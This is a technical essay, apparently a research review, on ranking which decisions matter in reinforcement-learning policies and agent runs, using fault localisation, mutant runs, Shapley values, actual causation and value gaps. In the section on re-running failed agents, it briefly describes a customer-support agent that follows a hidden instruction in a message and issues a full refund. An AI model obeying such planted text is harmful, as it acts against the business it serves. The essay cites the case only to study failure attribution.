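With the replacement as the suspect, Wong-II gives the first state a score of 24 and the idle state a score of 0. Zoltar gives them about 0.0007 and 0.00007. The method uses only the order of the scores.

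The formulas can rank states differently. If a state is idle and a share $f$ of the runs that reach it fail, its Ochiai score is $\sqrt{\mu f}$ on average. This score rises with $f$, even though the decision there doesn't affect whether the run fails. With $\mu = 0.4$, an idle state where 90% of runs fail has an Ochiai score of 0.60, while a state where the comparison action raises the failure rate from 20% to 50% scores only 0.56. Tarantula ranks the two correctly, with 0.50 for the idle state and 0.68 for the other.

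Tarantula has a different weakness in that it ignores the number of runs. Suppose only two runs reach an idle state, one with each action, and runs from there fail half the time. There is a 25% chance that the run with the comparison action fails and the other passes. In that case, Tarantula and Ochiai both give the idle state a perfect score of 1. Wong-II also gives it 1, but that is a low score for Wong-II, since states that hundreds of runs reach can score far higher.

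No formula is best for every program, so the usual advice is to use several. Pouget and colleagues use four and report the best result at each point. This gives their method some advantage over a single random ranking, though probably not enough to explain the large differences they found.

### Why "non-causal" is only partly right

McNamee and Chockler call this ranking "non-causal" to distinguish it from their own. The label fits ordinary spectrum-based debugging, where the programmer observes which lines run without changing anything, and a recent use of the method on groups of language models that work together. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) has such a group repeat the same task and scores agents and actions by how often they appear in failed and successful runs. This method beat 12 others on a benchmark of failures. However, it does not randomise when an agent acts, so an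 agent that steps in only when the others are in trouble could be wrongly blamed for the failure, like the line that prints the error message. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) objects instead that methods of this kind often overlook the finer meaning of what the agents write.

In mutant runs, a coin toss determines whether an action is replaced. When the agent reaches a state, the toss doesn't depend on anything that happened earlier in the run. Runs with the comparison action and runs with the policy's action therefore differ only by chance up to that point, as in a randomized experiment. In the example above, 80% of runs with the comparison action failed, compared with 30% of runs with the policy's action. The difference of 50 percentage points estimates the effect of the replacement, with a 95% interval from about 33 to 67. This comparison relies on leaving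 out runs that never reached the state. Ordinary debugging also counts tests that never execute the line, and these may differ from the other tests in many ways.

This effect differs from the contribution in McNamee and Chockler's formula because it is measured in a policy damaged by other replacements. Suppose an agent must cross eleven narrow bridges in a row, and the comparison action is fatal on each one. For the intact policy, the whole reward depends on each decision. In mutant runs with $\mu=0.2$, an agent that keeps its own action on the first bridge has a $0.8^{10}$, or 11%, chance of keeping it on the other ten. The first decision therefore changes the chance of success by only 11 percentage points, while the last changes it by 100. Ochiai scores the first decision 0.47 and the last 1. Tarantula scores both 1, because no run passes after a replacement on either bridge.

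The damage can also reveal decisions that would seem unimportant if only one were changed at a time. Suppose the agent can turn off the road at either of two junctions, and both lead to the goal. If the intact policy misses the first turn, it still reaches the goal by taking the second. In mutant runs, the agent misses the second turn one time in five, so missing the first lowers its chance of reaching the goal by 20 percentage points.

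Repeating the replacement also changes the result. On the lava floor, turning right at the edge instead of left reduced the reward very little, because the policy turned back and then continued upward. In a mutant run that replaces the left turn with a right turn, the agent turns right, turns back, and arrives in the same state again (if the state leaves out the step counter), where it has to turn right again. Unless another replacement breaks the loop, it spins until time runs out and earns no reward. A decision with a contribution of 0.018 then seems to be worth the whole reward of 0.874. The method here estimates the effect of always acting differently in that state during the run, which can be much larger than the effect of doing so once.

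McNamee and Chockler also use mutant runs, so their ranking and this one probably differ mainly in how they use the counts. This may partly explain why the two rankings performed about equally well on the twenty lava floors.

### How few states a pruned policy needs

Pouget and colleagues tested their rankings with pruned policies, restoring the original policy's actions in stages, starting with the highest-ranked states. At each stage they ran the pruned policy for 100 episodes in MiniGrid and CartPole and 50 in each Atari game. They recorded the smallest share of states in which restoring the actions recovered 90% of the original performance. For Atari, they counted the average score of random play as 0% and the trained policy's score as 100%.

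The next table gives this share for the fault-localisation ranking and for a random one, with "repeat the previous action" as the comparison action. It also shows how often the pruned policy took the original policy's action while playing.

| | States kept, ranked | States kept, random | Steps using the policy, ranked | Steps using the policy, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 49% | 99% | 76% | 98% |
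| CartPole | 31% | 65% | 22% | 69% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% | 78% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% | 99% |
| Krull | 75% | 99% | 35% | 98% |
| Phoenix | 30% | 92% | 97% | 92% |
| DemonAttack | 20% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| StarGunner | 40% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The ranking clearly beats a random order when measured by the share of states. In the MiniGrid heatmap, the turns score high, but so do some states in which the agent faces down the right-hand column, and these are harder to explain from the picture alone. Even in Krull, where the pruned policy had to keep most of its states, it used the trained policy's actions on only about a third of steps. Levin and Chockler later did better there by ranking groups of states.

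Pruning looks much less effective in many Atari games when measured by share of steps. In DemonAttack, the pruned policy kept the original policy's action in only 20% of states, but those states came up on 98% of steps, so it was hardly simpler to watch than the original. The two figures differ so much because the list includes every state that the mutant runs reached, and many of those rarely occur in normal play. The pruned policies reached the 90% mark in 17 Atari games, but in 13 of these they still used the original policy on at least 84% of steps. In Phoenix, the pruned policy used it on more steps than a policy pruned by random ranking did.

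Ranking states by how often they occur also benefits from the gap between the share of states and the share of steps. In CartPole and Krull, restoring the most common states first appears to work well when measured by the share of states, since a few common states cover most of an episode. It does much worse when measured by the share of steps.

Pouget and colleagues say that pruned policies often perform similarly to the original policy, or only slightly worse, when they take the default action in 90% of states. But only Breakout recovered 90% of the original performance with as few as 10% of its states restored. Their statement better fits the results for recovering half the performance, which took 6% of states in CartPole and 10% in Berzerk, Breakout and Pong.

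These results judge a ranking by the reward that a pruned policy earns, which is only indirect evidence that the ranking is right. The reward also doesn't rise steadily as the policy's decisions are restored in more states. Restoring one decision may send the agent along a new route where the next necessary decision is still missing. The reported curves therefore show, for each share of states, the best performance at that share or any smaller one.

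### Six games that never recovered

In Alien, BankHeist, Boxing, ChopperCommand, RoadRunner and YarsRevenge, no pruned policy reached the 90% mark, even with every ranked state restored. The pruned policy still uses the comparison action in any state that the mutant runs never reached, because the ranking doesn't include those states. In Boxing, 75% of the states that came up in play had not appeared in the mutant runs, and the pruned policy recovered only 30% of the performance.

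Four of the six games reached the 50% mark with only 23% to 35% of the ranked states. Alien and Boxing never reached it. The problem in these games may be more that the ranking covers too few of the relevant states than that it orders them wrongly.

Pouget and colleagues suggest making more mutant runs, grouping states better, or letting the original policy act in states that have no rank. They tried better grouping in Breakout, using only the positions of the ball and the paddle. The pruned policy then needed 40% of the states, up from 10%, but it used the original policy on 41% of steps, down from 54%. The percentages of states are hard to compare because the rise came partly from having far fewer groups. The share of steps is easier to compare, and it improved.

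### What changes with a random comparison action

In several games, switching to a random alternative action changes the share of steps on which the pruned policy uses the original policy even more than it changes the share of states. In Pong, this share of steps was 42% when the alternative was to repeat the previous action and 96% when it was random. The share rose from 54% to 95% in Breakout and from 22% to 61% in CartPole, but fell from 97% to 71% in Phoenix.

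So a default can replace the Pong policy in more than half of its steps only if it keeps the paddle doing what it was already doing. That is a useful finding about Pong, where a movement usually has to last several steps, but it does not mean that most of the policy's actions could be swapped for any other action without effect.

The MiniGrid figure hardly changed, going from 49% of states to 51%. This is somewhat surprising, because a random action may turn the agent off a straight path, while repeating the previous action never does. The policy can probably correct a stray turn, so walking straight is fairly unimportant in either comparison.

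### Strong and weak CartPole policies

Pouget and colleagues also used a ranking to compare a good policy with a bad one. They trained one CartPole policy until it earned the full reward of 200 and stopped training another when it earned 97. They ranked the states for the good policy and checked how often the two policies chose the same action over 1,000 runs.

The policies agreed in about 64% of all states, and in 80% of the top 10% of states by Tarantula score. They disagreed a great deal in the 10% of states that occurred most often. Pouget and colleagues suggest that training gets the most important decisions right first, and that most of the difference between a good and a bad policy is in the lower-ranked states.

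The pruning results offer some support for this. A pruned CartPole policy that uses its own actions in only the top 6% of states recovers half of the full reward, close to what the weak policy earns. Getting a few urgent decisions right may be enough to keep the pole up for about 100 steps.

The weak policy's agreement with the strong one doesn't by itself show where the weak policy loses reward. CartPole has only two actions, so two policies that chose at random would agree half the time. The weak policy also differs from the strong one in a fifth of the states where a wrong action is most likely to drop the pole, and those disagreements might account for the whole difference in reward. A direct test would replace the weak policy's actions with the strong policy's, first only in the top 10% of states and then only in the remaining 90%, and compare how much reward each change recovers.

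## Decisions that matter only in combination

Fault localisation scores each state separately, as does McNamee and Chockler's formula. These scores can mislead when the reward a decision adds depends on what the agent does in other states.

### Two keys and a door

Suppose an agent walks through two rooms to a locked door with the goal behind it. Each room contains a key, and the policy picks up both. The comparison action is to walk past the key, and the agent never goes back for a key it has missed. The return is 1 if the agent gets through the door and 0 otherwise.

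The door comes in two versions. Either key opens the one-key door. The two-lock door needs both.

| Keys the agent picks up | Return at the one-key door | Return at the two-lock door |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | 1 | 0 |
| Only the second | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

At the one-key door, replacing either decision alone leaves the return at 1, so both decisions have a contribution of zero and look idle. But a user who removes every decision that looks idle removes both, and the agent never gets through.

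At the two-lock door, replacing either decision loses the whole return. Each decision has a contribution of 1, so the contributions add up to 2, although the agent can earn only 1. For an agent that has to cross eleven narrow bridges in a row, they would add up to 11. A user can predict from a list of contributions what happens after one replacement, but not after two.

### Dividing the credit

Shapley values can divide a return among decisions, just as they can divide a result among the features of a state. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ decisions. Let $v(S)$ be the expected return when the agent keeps the policy's action for the decisions in the set $S$ and takes the comparison action for all the others. The Shapley value of decision $i$ is

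$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is what decision $i$ adds when the agent already keeps the decisions in $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those decisions come before $i$. The same value results from starting with the comparison action everywhere, restoring the policy's decisions one at a time, and averaging each one's contribution over all orders.

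With two keys, the decisions can come in two orders. At the one-key door, whichever decision comes first raises the return from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each decision comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets a credit of (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5. At the two-lock door, the first decision adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each again gets 0.5, and the credit adds up to 1 at both doors.

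*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) lists the properties that make this division attractive. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable decisions get equal shares, and a decision that never changes anything gets zero. If the reward is a sum of several parts, each decision's share of the whole is the sum of its shares of the parts.

The user still has to choose a comparison action. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, give three options: a random action, the action of a fixed reference policy, or a new draw from the policy being explained. They use the new draw in training. For a finished deterministic policy, a new draw would make every Shapley value zero, just as the advantage of the policy's chosen action is always zero.

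A decision with a small Shapley value isn't necessarily safe to replace. Each of the eleven bridge decisions gets 1/11, or about 0.09, although a mistake on any bridge is fatal. With more than 20 bridges, each would get less than 0.05, the threshold for an idle decision on the lava floor.

### Telling a backup from a joint need

The Shapley values are the same at both doors, but a user would want to treat the two policies differently. At the one-key door, the agent can skip a key. At the two-lock door, it can't. An interaction term separates the cases by comparing what two decisions add together with what each adds alone:

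$$I_{12} = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

This gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 at the one-key door and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 at the two-lock door. A negative result means that the decisions back each other up, and a positive one means that they need each other. When there are other decisions too, the Shapley interaction index averages this difference over which of them the agent keeps. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the formula:

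$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\big]$$

Li and colleagues define their sets by the decisions the agent replaces rather than the ones it keeps. This reverses the sign of the interaction but leaves the Shapley values unchanged.

An episode with 600 decisions has 179,700 pairs, too many to calculate every term. Mutant runs give a clue with less computation. If the agent skips the other key with probability $\mu$, picking up this one raises the chance of success by $\mu$ at the one-key door and by $1-\mu$ at the two-lock door. At a mutation rate of 0.2, the effects are 0.2 and 0.8. Averaged evenly over all rates from 0 to 1, both are 0.5, which is again the Shapley value. One can therefore repeat the mutant runs at a higher rate and see how each decision's effect changes. If the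 effect grows, the policy probably has a backup for that decision, and if it shrinks, the decision probably depends on others. A decision that has a backup and also depends on others may show no change, because the two tendencies can cancel.

### What Shapley values cost

An exact calculation needs the expected return for every subset of decisions, and $n$ decisions have $2^n$ subsets. The 14 decisions on the lava floor have 16,384 subsets, and an Atari game with 600 decisions has about $4 \times 10^{180}$. If chance is involved, each subset also needs many rollouts.

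The usual shortcut is to sample some of the orders. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) explains that one random order takes $n+1$ evaluations and yields an estimate for every decision. The average over many orders is unbiased, and its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of orders. For 600 decisions, 1,000 orders would take about 600,000 evaluations, which is a lot but feasible.

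Tang and colleagues checked the shortcut against exact values. They simulated economies and financial markets in which language models are the participants, and asked which actions had led to extreme events such as soaring inflation. Experts chose the safe alternatives used as comparison actions. With four participants and five time steps, there were 20 actions and so about a million subsets. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of values are proportional. With 1,000 samples, or roughly 20,000 evaluations, the average similarity was above 0.99 for all five models in both simulations. With ten samples, it ranged from 0.66 to 0.98.

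Cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest values, so this is good evidence that sampling finds the most influential actions. It is weaker evidence about the small values, which we need to judge whether an odd-looking decision is idle.

Li and colleagues reduce the computation further. They replace a random set of actions in a recorded run, simulate what would have followed, and use that single alternative run to update the estimates for all the actions at once. A learned value estimate can replace part of the simulation, which reduces noise but can introduce bias. They tested the method on small problems where the correct credit can be calculated.

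### Ranking clusters of states

Levin and Chockler look for useful combinations without calculating Shapley values. They suspect that in complex environments a single state rarely matters much by itself, so they rank groups of states. Their default action is to repeat the previous one, and the procedure has six steps:

1. Make two suites of mutant runs, one with a high mutation rate and one with a low rate, such as 0.8 and 0.2. For each entry in a suite, use the same random choice of states over several episodes and average the reward.
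2. In the high-rate suite, called "+", take the successful entries and record the few states in which the agent kept the policy's action. In the low-rate suite, called "−", take the unsuccessful entries and record the few states in which it used the default.
3. Give each state in each recorded set a weight.
4. Put the weights in a matrix with a row for each state and a column for each recorded set. Make one matrix for each suite and a third for both together.
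5. Apply principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the combinations of rows that account for most of the variation between columns. Each combination, or component, gives every state a coefficient. From each of the leading components, take a fixed share of the states, those with the largest coefficients regardless of sign. These states form a cluster.
6. For each cluster, run a policy that keeps its own actions only in that cluster. Rank the clusters by the average reward.

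The weights in step 3 adapt TF-IDF, a formula from text search that rates a word highly if it is frequent in one document but rare in the whole collection. Here the recorded sets take the place of documents and the states take the place of words. The weight of state $t$ in set $D$ is

$$w(D,t) = \frac{R(D)^2 - T}{\log_\delta\big(C(t)+\delta\big)}$$

$R(D)$ is the average reward of that entry, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within its suite. $T$ is 0 for the "+" suite and 1 for the "−" suite. $C(t)$ is the number of recorded sets that contain the state, and the user chooses $\delta$. In the "+" suite, a set with a rescaled reward of 0.9 gives its states a numerator of 0.81, while one with 0.3 gives them only 0.09. In the "−" suite, a set with a rescaled reward of 0 gives its states −1. The denominator reduces the weight of common states. With $\delta = 10$, it halves the weight of a state that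 appears in 90 sets. Ordinary TF-IDF would reduce the weight of a state that appears in every set to about zero, which would be a mistake here because a state in every successful set may be essential.

The keys show why two suites help. At the one-key door, a successful "+" set contains at least one of the pickups, and a failed "−" set contains both. At the two-lock door, a successful "+" set contains both, and a failed "−" set contains at least one. The suites therefore contain enough information to distinguish backup from joint need, but step 5 discards some of it. Pickups that can replace each other tend to appear in different "+" sets, so their coefficients have opposite signs. The method ignores the signs, so it may put both in the same cluster, as it might with two pickups that are both needed.

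Principal component analysis could also miss a decision that every success requires. The method relies on variation, and such a decision appears in every "+" set, so its weight varies only with the reward. The combined matrix reduces this risk because the decision has positive weights in one suite and negative weights in the other. Levin and Chockler chose the signs for this purpose.

The detailed results cover two Atari games, Bowling and Krull. In both, pruned policies built from any of the three cluster rankings recovered most of the reward with clearly fewer states than fault localisation needed. The comparison was closer with a simple ranking that restores the most common states first. In Bowling, that ranking needed fewer states than the clusters did. Measured by the share of steps on which the agent used the original policy, the "−" clusters mostly matched the simple ranking. They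 reached 80% of the reward with a smaller share of steps, but needed a larger share to reach 95%. In Krull, the "+" clusters beat every other method on this measure.

Levin and Chockler infer that Krull has a set of states that are neither especially common nor individually important, but that together recover much of the reward. This is plausible, but the good result could also come from selection. Step 6 tests each cluster and sorts the clusters by the reward they earn, while fault localisation ranks states without first testing the top-ranked ones as a group. One could check for a real combination by restoring each half of a Krull cluster separately and seeing whether the two gains add up to less than the gain from the whole cluster.

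Bowling and Krull were also the games that suited the method best. In many other Atari games, clustering beat either fault localisation or the frequency ranking but lost to the other. The paper, which does not name these games, recommends trying several ranking methods on each policy and using whichever prunes it best.

### Re-running a failed language model agent

Combinations of decisions also make it harder to find the step that made a language model agent fail. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides on the refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. The refund is the harmful action, but it only carries out a decision the agent had already made.

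Shah's program uses rollouts in which the same model chooses again at one recorded step, and measures how much less often the run then ends badly. But choosing again at one step also changes everything after it. Suppose only the second of three steps matters, and the agent gets it wrong 30% of the time. Re-running a failed run from the second step lowers the chance of failure from 100% to 30%. Re-running it from the irrelevant first step does the same, because the agent then repeats the second step too.

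To deal with this, Shah uses a point-of-commitment rule, which attributes the failure to the latest step whose measured effect is clearly different from zero. In the example, re-running from the third step never prevents the failure, so the rule correctly picks the second. The rule finds the last chance to avoid the failure, which may come after the original mistake. If the support agent sometimes cancels a bad refund while writing the confirmation, the rule could pick the confirmation step.

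The rule also names only one step, even when a failure needed two. For such cases the program estimates Shapley values from sampled orders. Shah tested it on an artificial three-step process with a known answer, in which the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. The figures given for the test imply that each of these steps goes wrong 30% of the time when the program draws it again. The chance of a bad outcome is then 1 with both mistakes kept, 0.3 with one kept and 0.09 with neither kept. The exact Shapley value of each mistake is

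$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.3-0.09)+(1-0.3)\big] = 0.455$$

The program's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps and about 0 for the third. Re-running from one step at a time would give effects of 0.91 and 0.70, which add up to 1.61, but the total to explain is only 0.91. Shah reports the same kind of overcounting in the test.

The test shows that the program does its arithmetic correctly on a simple problem, but not how well the method works on real agents, whose steps influence each other and whose tools may have effects that a re-run can't undo. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools to avoid such effects.

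An alternative is to have a language model read the transcript and name the step that caused the failure. Shah's figure of about 14% accuracy for this method is out of date. It comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which collected 184 failed runs in a benchmark called Who&When. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which found the right step in 43% to 52% of the shorter runs and 25% to 39% of the longer ones. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a model trace how information passes from step to step. This raised accuracy on the whole benchmark to between 49% and 53%, compared with 15% to 18% when the same models read the transcript once and answered.

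A judge still misses about half of the steps, and the benchmark can't test whether it recognises combinations. For each failure, Zhang and colleagues had experts label only one step, the earliest whose correction would have led to success. In Shah's artificial failure, both mistakes were necessary, so correcting either would have prevented the bad outcome. The benchmark's convention would pick out only the earlier mistake, and the point-of-commitment rule only the later one.

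### One change that repairs a failure

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) starts from a failed run and looks for one step whose correction turns the run into a success. A language model proposes three small corrections for each step. The program applies each one and updates the later steps. A step counts as responsible if at least one of its corrections leads to success.

The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. Two simpler methods, in which a model criticises its own answer and tries again, provide a comparison:

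| Task | Failed runs | CausalFlow | Self-Refine | Self-Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 330 | 52.4% | 2.9% | 21.3% |
| Python programming | 488 | 41.2% | 80.3% | 56.4% |
| Hard web questions | 146 | 21.9% | 16.7% | 17.3% |
| Medical browsing | 335 | 44.5% | 3.8% | 6.7% |

In programming, the simpler methods repaired more failures but rewrote more of the code. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that many failures come from one or a few steps.

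The repair rates look better than they are for several reasons. In school maths, the agent had to write its steps in a special format, which lowered its initial accuracy from 88.1% to 75.0%. The repairs brought it back to 88.1%, so they may largely have fixed mistakes that the format caused. In the two web tasks, a language model predicted whether a corrected run would succeed. After checking 30 repairs from each task by hand, the researchers lowered the rates to 19.9% and 38.4%. The model that proposed corrections was also given the right answer, though it was told not to use it directly. Without the answer, the repair rate for hard web questions fell by 21 percentage points, which is nearly the entire rate if the comparison used the same runs.

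When later steps involve chance, requiring only one success in three tries can also make an irrelevant step look responsible. An agent that succeeds in 20% of re-runs regardless of the correction will succeed at least once in three tries 49% of the time.

Correcting one decision at a time handles combinations much as replacing one at a time does. Suppose an agent has walked past both keys. At the one-key door, correcting either decision repairs the run, so both count as responsible. At the two-lock door, neither correction is enough alone, so both decisions score zero unless the agent happens to fix the other mistake in the re-run. Some of the 57.3% of failures that CausalFlow could not repair may have needed more than one correction. Others had different causes, such as a search that never found the necessary information.

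### Backups and actual causation

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual causation covers questions about single events, such as which decisions caused one recorded episode to succeed. It starts from the but-for test, which counts a decision as a cause if the episode would have failed without it. Both pickups pass this test at the two-lock door, but neither passes at the one-key door, even though the agent needed a key, because without one key it would still have had the other.

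Halpern and Pearl's original definition therefore allows the test under changed circumstances, with some restrictions. If the agent had walked past the second key, success would have depended on the first, so the first pickup counts as a cause. The second counts for the same reason. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) allows other facts to be held fixed only as they were in the actual episode. The agent did pick up the second key, so a test of the first pickup can't suppose that it didn't. Neither pickup is then a cause by itself, but the two together are the cause, because success disappears only if both change. At the two-lock door, each pickup is a cause under every version of the definition.

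Holding facts fixed is most useful when a backup was never used. In the poisoned tea example, the shot fails the but-for test because the poison would have killed Victoria anyway. But if we hold fixed the fact that the poison never took effect and remove the shot, she survives, so the shot is a cause and the poison is not. Similarly, when an agent turns off the road at the first of two usable junctions, that turn is a cause of its success, although its contribution is zero.

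Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* extends the original definition by giving each cause a degree of responsibility, $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each winning voter's responsibility is 1. The pickups get 1/2 each at the one-key door and 1 each at the two-lock door. Unlike the Shapley value, this measure distinguishes the two cases, but its values don't add up to the total.

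Halpern's definition of causation can give strange answers when one action is a response to another. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, discuss a bodyguard who puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin sees this and adds poison, and the victim survives. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the definition counts the antidote as a cause of survival, even though the assassin would not have added the poison without it. A trained policy also chooses its actions in response to what has happened, so holding a later action fixed while changing an earlier one can produce an episode that the policy would never have played.

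Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that accounts for how each agent chooses its actions. They compared it with the other definitions in a 12-action version of the card game Goofspiel. In most games, Halpern's definition ignored how the players choose when it treated at least two of the actions. Correcting for such problems changed the players' degrees of responsibility, and the largest total change ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on how the researchers calculated responsibility. Most games also had at least 13 actual causes, counting combinations, so the definition would not give someone debugging a policy a short list of decisions to check first.

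## Importance scores from value estimates and trained masks

Rollouts, mutant runs and Shapley values all need many new episodes. Other methods train once, or use what the agent has already learned, and can then score any number of states with little computation per state. A policy trained with an algorithm such as DQN, for example, already has a network that estimates the action-values in every state.

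### Gaps between action-values

In 2018, Amir and Amir used such estimates to choose which moments of an agent's play to show to people. Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, give their score for a state, which is the best action-value minus the worst:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Huang and colleagues, also in 2018, looked for critical states by subtracting the average action-value from the best. For policies that choose at random, they used the policy's entropy:

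$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log_2 \pi(a \mid s)$$

Entropy is 0 when the policy always takes the same action and 2 bits when it chooses evenly among four. Low entropy marks an important state, because a policy that strongly favours one action has presumably learned that the others are worse. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) uses this score to decide where an alternative trajectory should begin. The paper describes the score as negative entropy, but its printed formula gives entropy itself, so maximising it would select the states where the policy is least sure.

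The next table applies the three scores to the made-up states A, B and C from earlier and to two new ones. In D, the policy has a habit that makes no difference, and in E it steps into the lava. Suppose the policy chooses evenly among all four actions in A and between the two safe ones in C, and takes the first-listed action 99% of the time in B, D and E.

| State | Action-values | Best − worst | Best − average | Entropy (low = important) | Contribution of the first action against a random one |
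|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, an odd-looking turn | 0.90, 0.90, 0.88, 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.00 | 0.01 |
| B, an ordinary step beside lava | 0.90, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| C, two safe actions and two fatal ones | 0.90, 0.90, 0, 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| D, an idle habit | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| E, a mistake beside lava | 0.10, 0.90, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.20 |

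Best minus worst ranks C first because it depends only on the highest and lowest action values. It would give the same score to a state where one of eighteen actions is fatal as to a state where seventeen are. Best minus average ranks B above C because three of the four actions in B are bad. Entropy can't distinguish the habit in D, which doesn't affect the return, from the vital action in B, because the policy favors one action equally strongly in both. Training can make a policy strongly favor an action that has no effect on the return, so low entropy is weak evidence that a decision matters.

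None of the three scores distinguishes B from E, although the policy chooses the right action in only one of them. Like criticality, the scores measure how much the choice of action matters in a state, not how good the chosen action is. The best action value minus the average equals the chosen action's contribution relative to a random action only if the policy has chosen the best action.

The gap between the best and worst actions is still useful for judging an odd-looking decision, because it is an upper bound on the decision's contribution. The policy's action and the comparison action both have values between the best and the worst, so they can't differ by more than the gap. If the gap is 0.02, as in A, the decision is idle at a threshold of 0.05 whatever the comparison action is. This holds only when one decision is replaced at a time. At the one-key door, each pickup has a gap of zero,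 but the agent still needs one of them.

Luss and colleagues object that states with large gaps can mislead people about what a policy is trying to do. They trained two policies in a small version of Pac-Man with one ghost and one pill that makes the ghost edible. The first policy was supposed to eat all the food and avoid the ghost, and it lost reward for eating the pill. For this policy, best minus worst picked out boards where Pac-Man was right beside the pill. The next move matters a lot on these boards, but a viewer who took them as the policy's goals would wrongly conclude that it was trying to eat the pill.

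The method that Luss and colleagues propose looks for states through which many of the policy's likeliest paths leave a region, such as the doorways between rooms. A doorway can have a small gap if an agent that misses it can turn round. The two methods therefore measure different things, and the Pac-Man boards are a reason to interpret gaps carefully, but not evidence that they are wrong. The user study by Luss and colleagues compared their method with one based on decision trees, so the case against gaps depends on the worked examples.

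### When the value estimates are wrong

All of this assumes correct action-values, but a trained network only estimates them. Random errors in the estimates make idle states look important. Suppose all four actions in a state are really worth 0.90, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best estimate will exceed the worst by about 0.10 on average. With the 18 actions of a full Atari joystick, the average gap rises to about 0.18. Ranking states by this score would put many idle states above one with a real gap of 0.08.

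Errors are also likely to be largest for the worst action in a state, where they do the most harm. The agent usually stopped trying that action early in training, so the network has seen few recent examples of what follows it. If the network has never learned that a certain step leads into lava, the gap there will be small, the state will be missing from the top of the list, and the ceiling on the decision's contribution will no longer hold.

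A few rollouts can check the estimates. It makes sense to run them on some low-ranked states as well as the top ones, because checking only the top ones can't reveal dangerous states that the network ranked too low.

### Testing a policy only where its choice matters

With an explicit model of the environment, a program can calculate the gaps instead of relying on a network. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, use this to test whether a policy is safe. The model must list the states, the actions and the probability of each next state. Their procedure repeats five steps:

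1. For each state, calculate the highest and lowest probability of staying safe, over every way of acting that fits what the policy has revealed so far. These are the optimistic and pessimistic estimates.
2. Mark a state as safe if even its pessimistic estimate meets the required probability, and as unsafe if even its optimistic estimate falls short.
3. Rank the states by the largest gap between two actions.
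4. Look up the policy's action in the top-ranked states only.
5. Delete the actions it did not choose in those states from the model, and start again.

The ranking uses optimistic estimates:

$$\text{rank}(s) = \max_{a,a'}\big[e_{\text{opt}}(s,a) - e_{\text{opt}}(s,a')\big]$$

Here $e_{\text{opt}}(s,a)$ is the highest probability of staying safe after taking action $a$ in state $s$. This is again the best action's value minus the worst action's, but calculated as if the agent then acts as safely as possible instead of following the policy.

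The lava floor shows why this saves work. Ignoring the step counter, the agent can be in 60 states before it reaches the goal or the lava (15 squares with four headings each). In 12 of them it faces a neighbouring lava square, so going forward ends in lava and turning keeps it safe. These 12 states have a rank of 1, and the other 48 have a rank of 0. A tester who finds that the policy turns in all 12 has proved that it never touches lava from any of the 60 states, without checking its choices in the other 48. If the policy goes forward in one of the 12, that state becomes unsafe. Any state with one action that leads there and another that avoids it then moves up the ranking, so the next round works backwards from the unsafe state.

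On a slippery gridworld with 196 states, 33 checks of a policy trained from a single starting state were enough to classify 145 states as safe and the other 51 as unsafe. Without the ranking, the same procedure had to check the policy in almost every state. After one round, the procedure classified a second policy, trained from many starting states, as safe in every state where safety was possible.

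Pranger and colleagues also tested policies for a drone that flies between buildings in wind, in a model with about 25,500 states. The ranking reduced the time for a full check from 1,793 seconds to 269 with the least wind noise, and from 4,016 to 2,422 with the most. The policies had been designed to be safe, but at the two highest noise levels the check found 15 and 775 states in which they were unsafe although a safe alternative existed.

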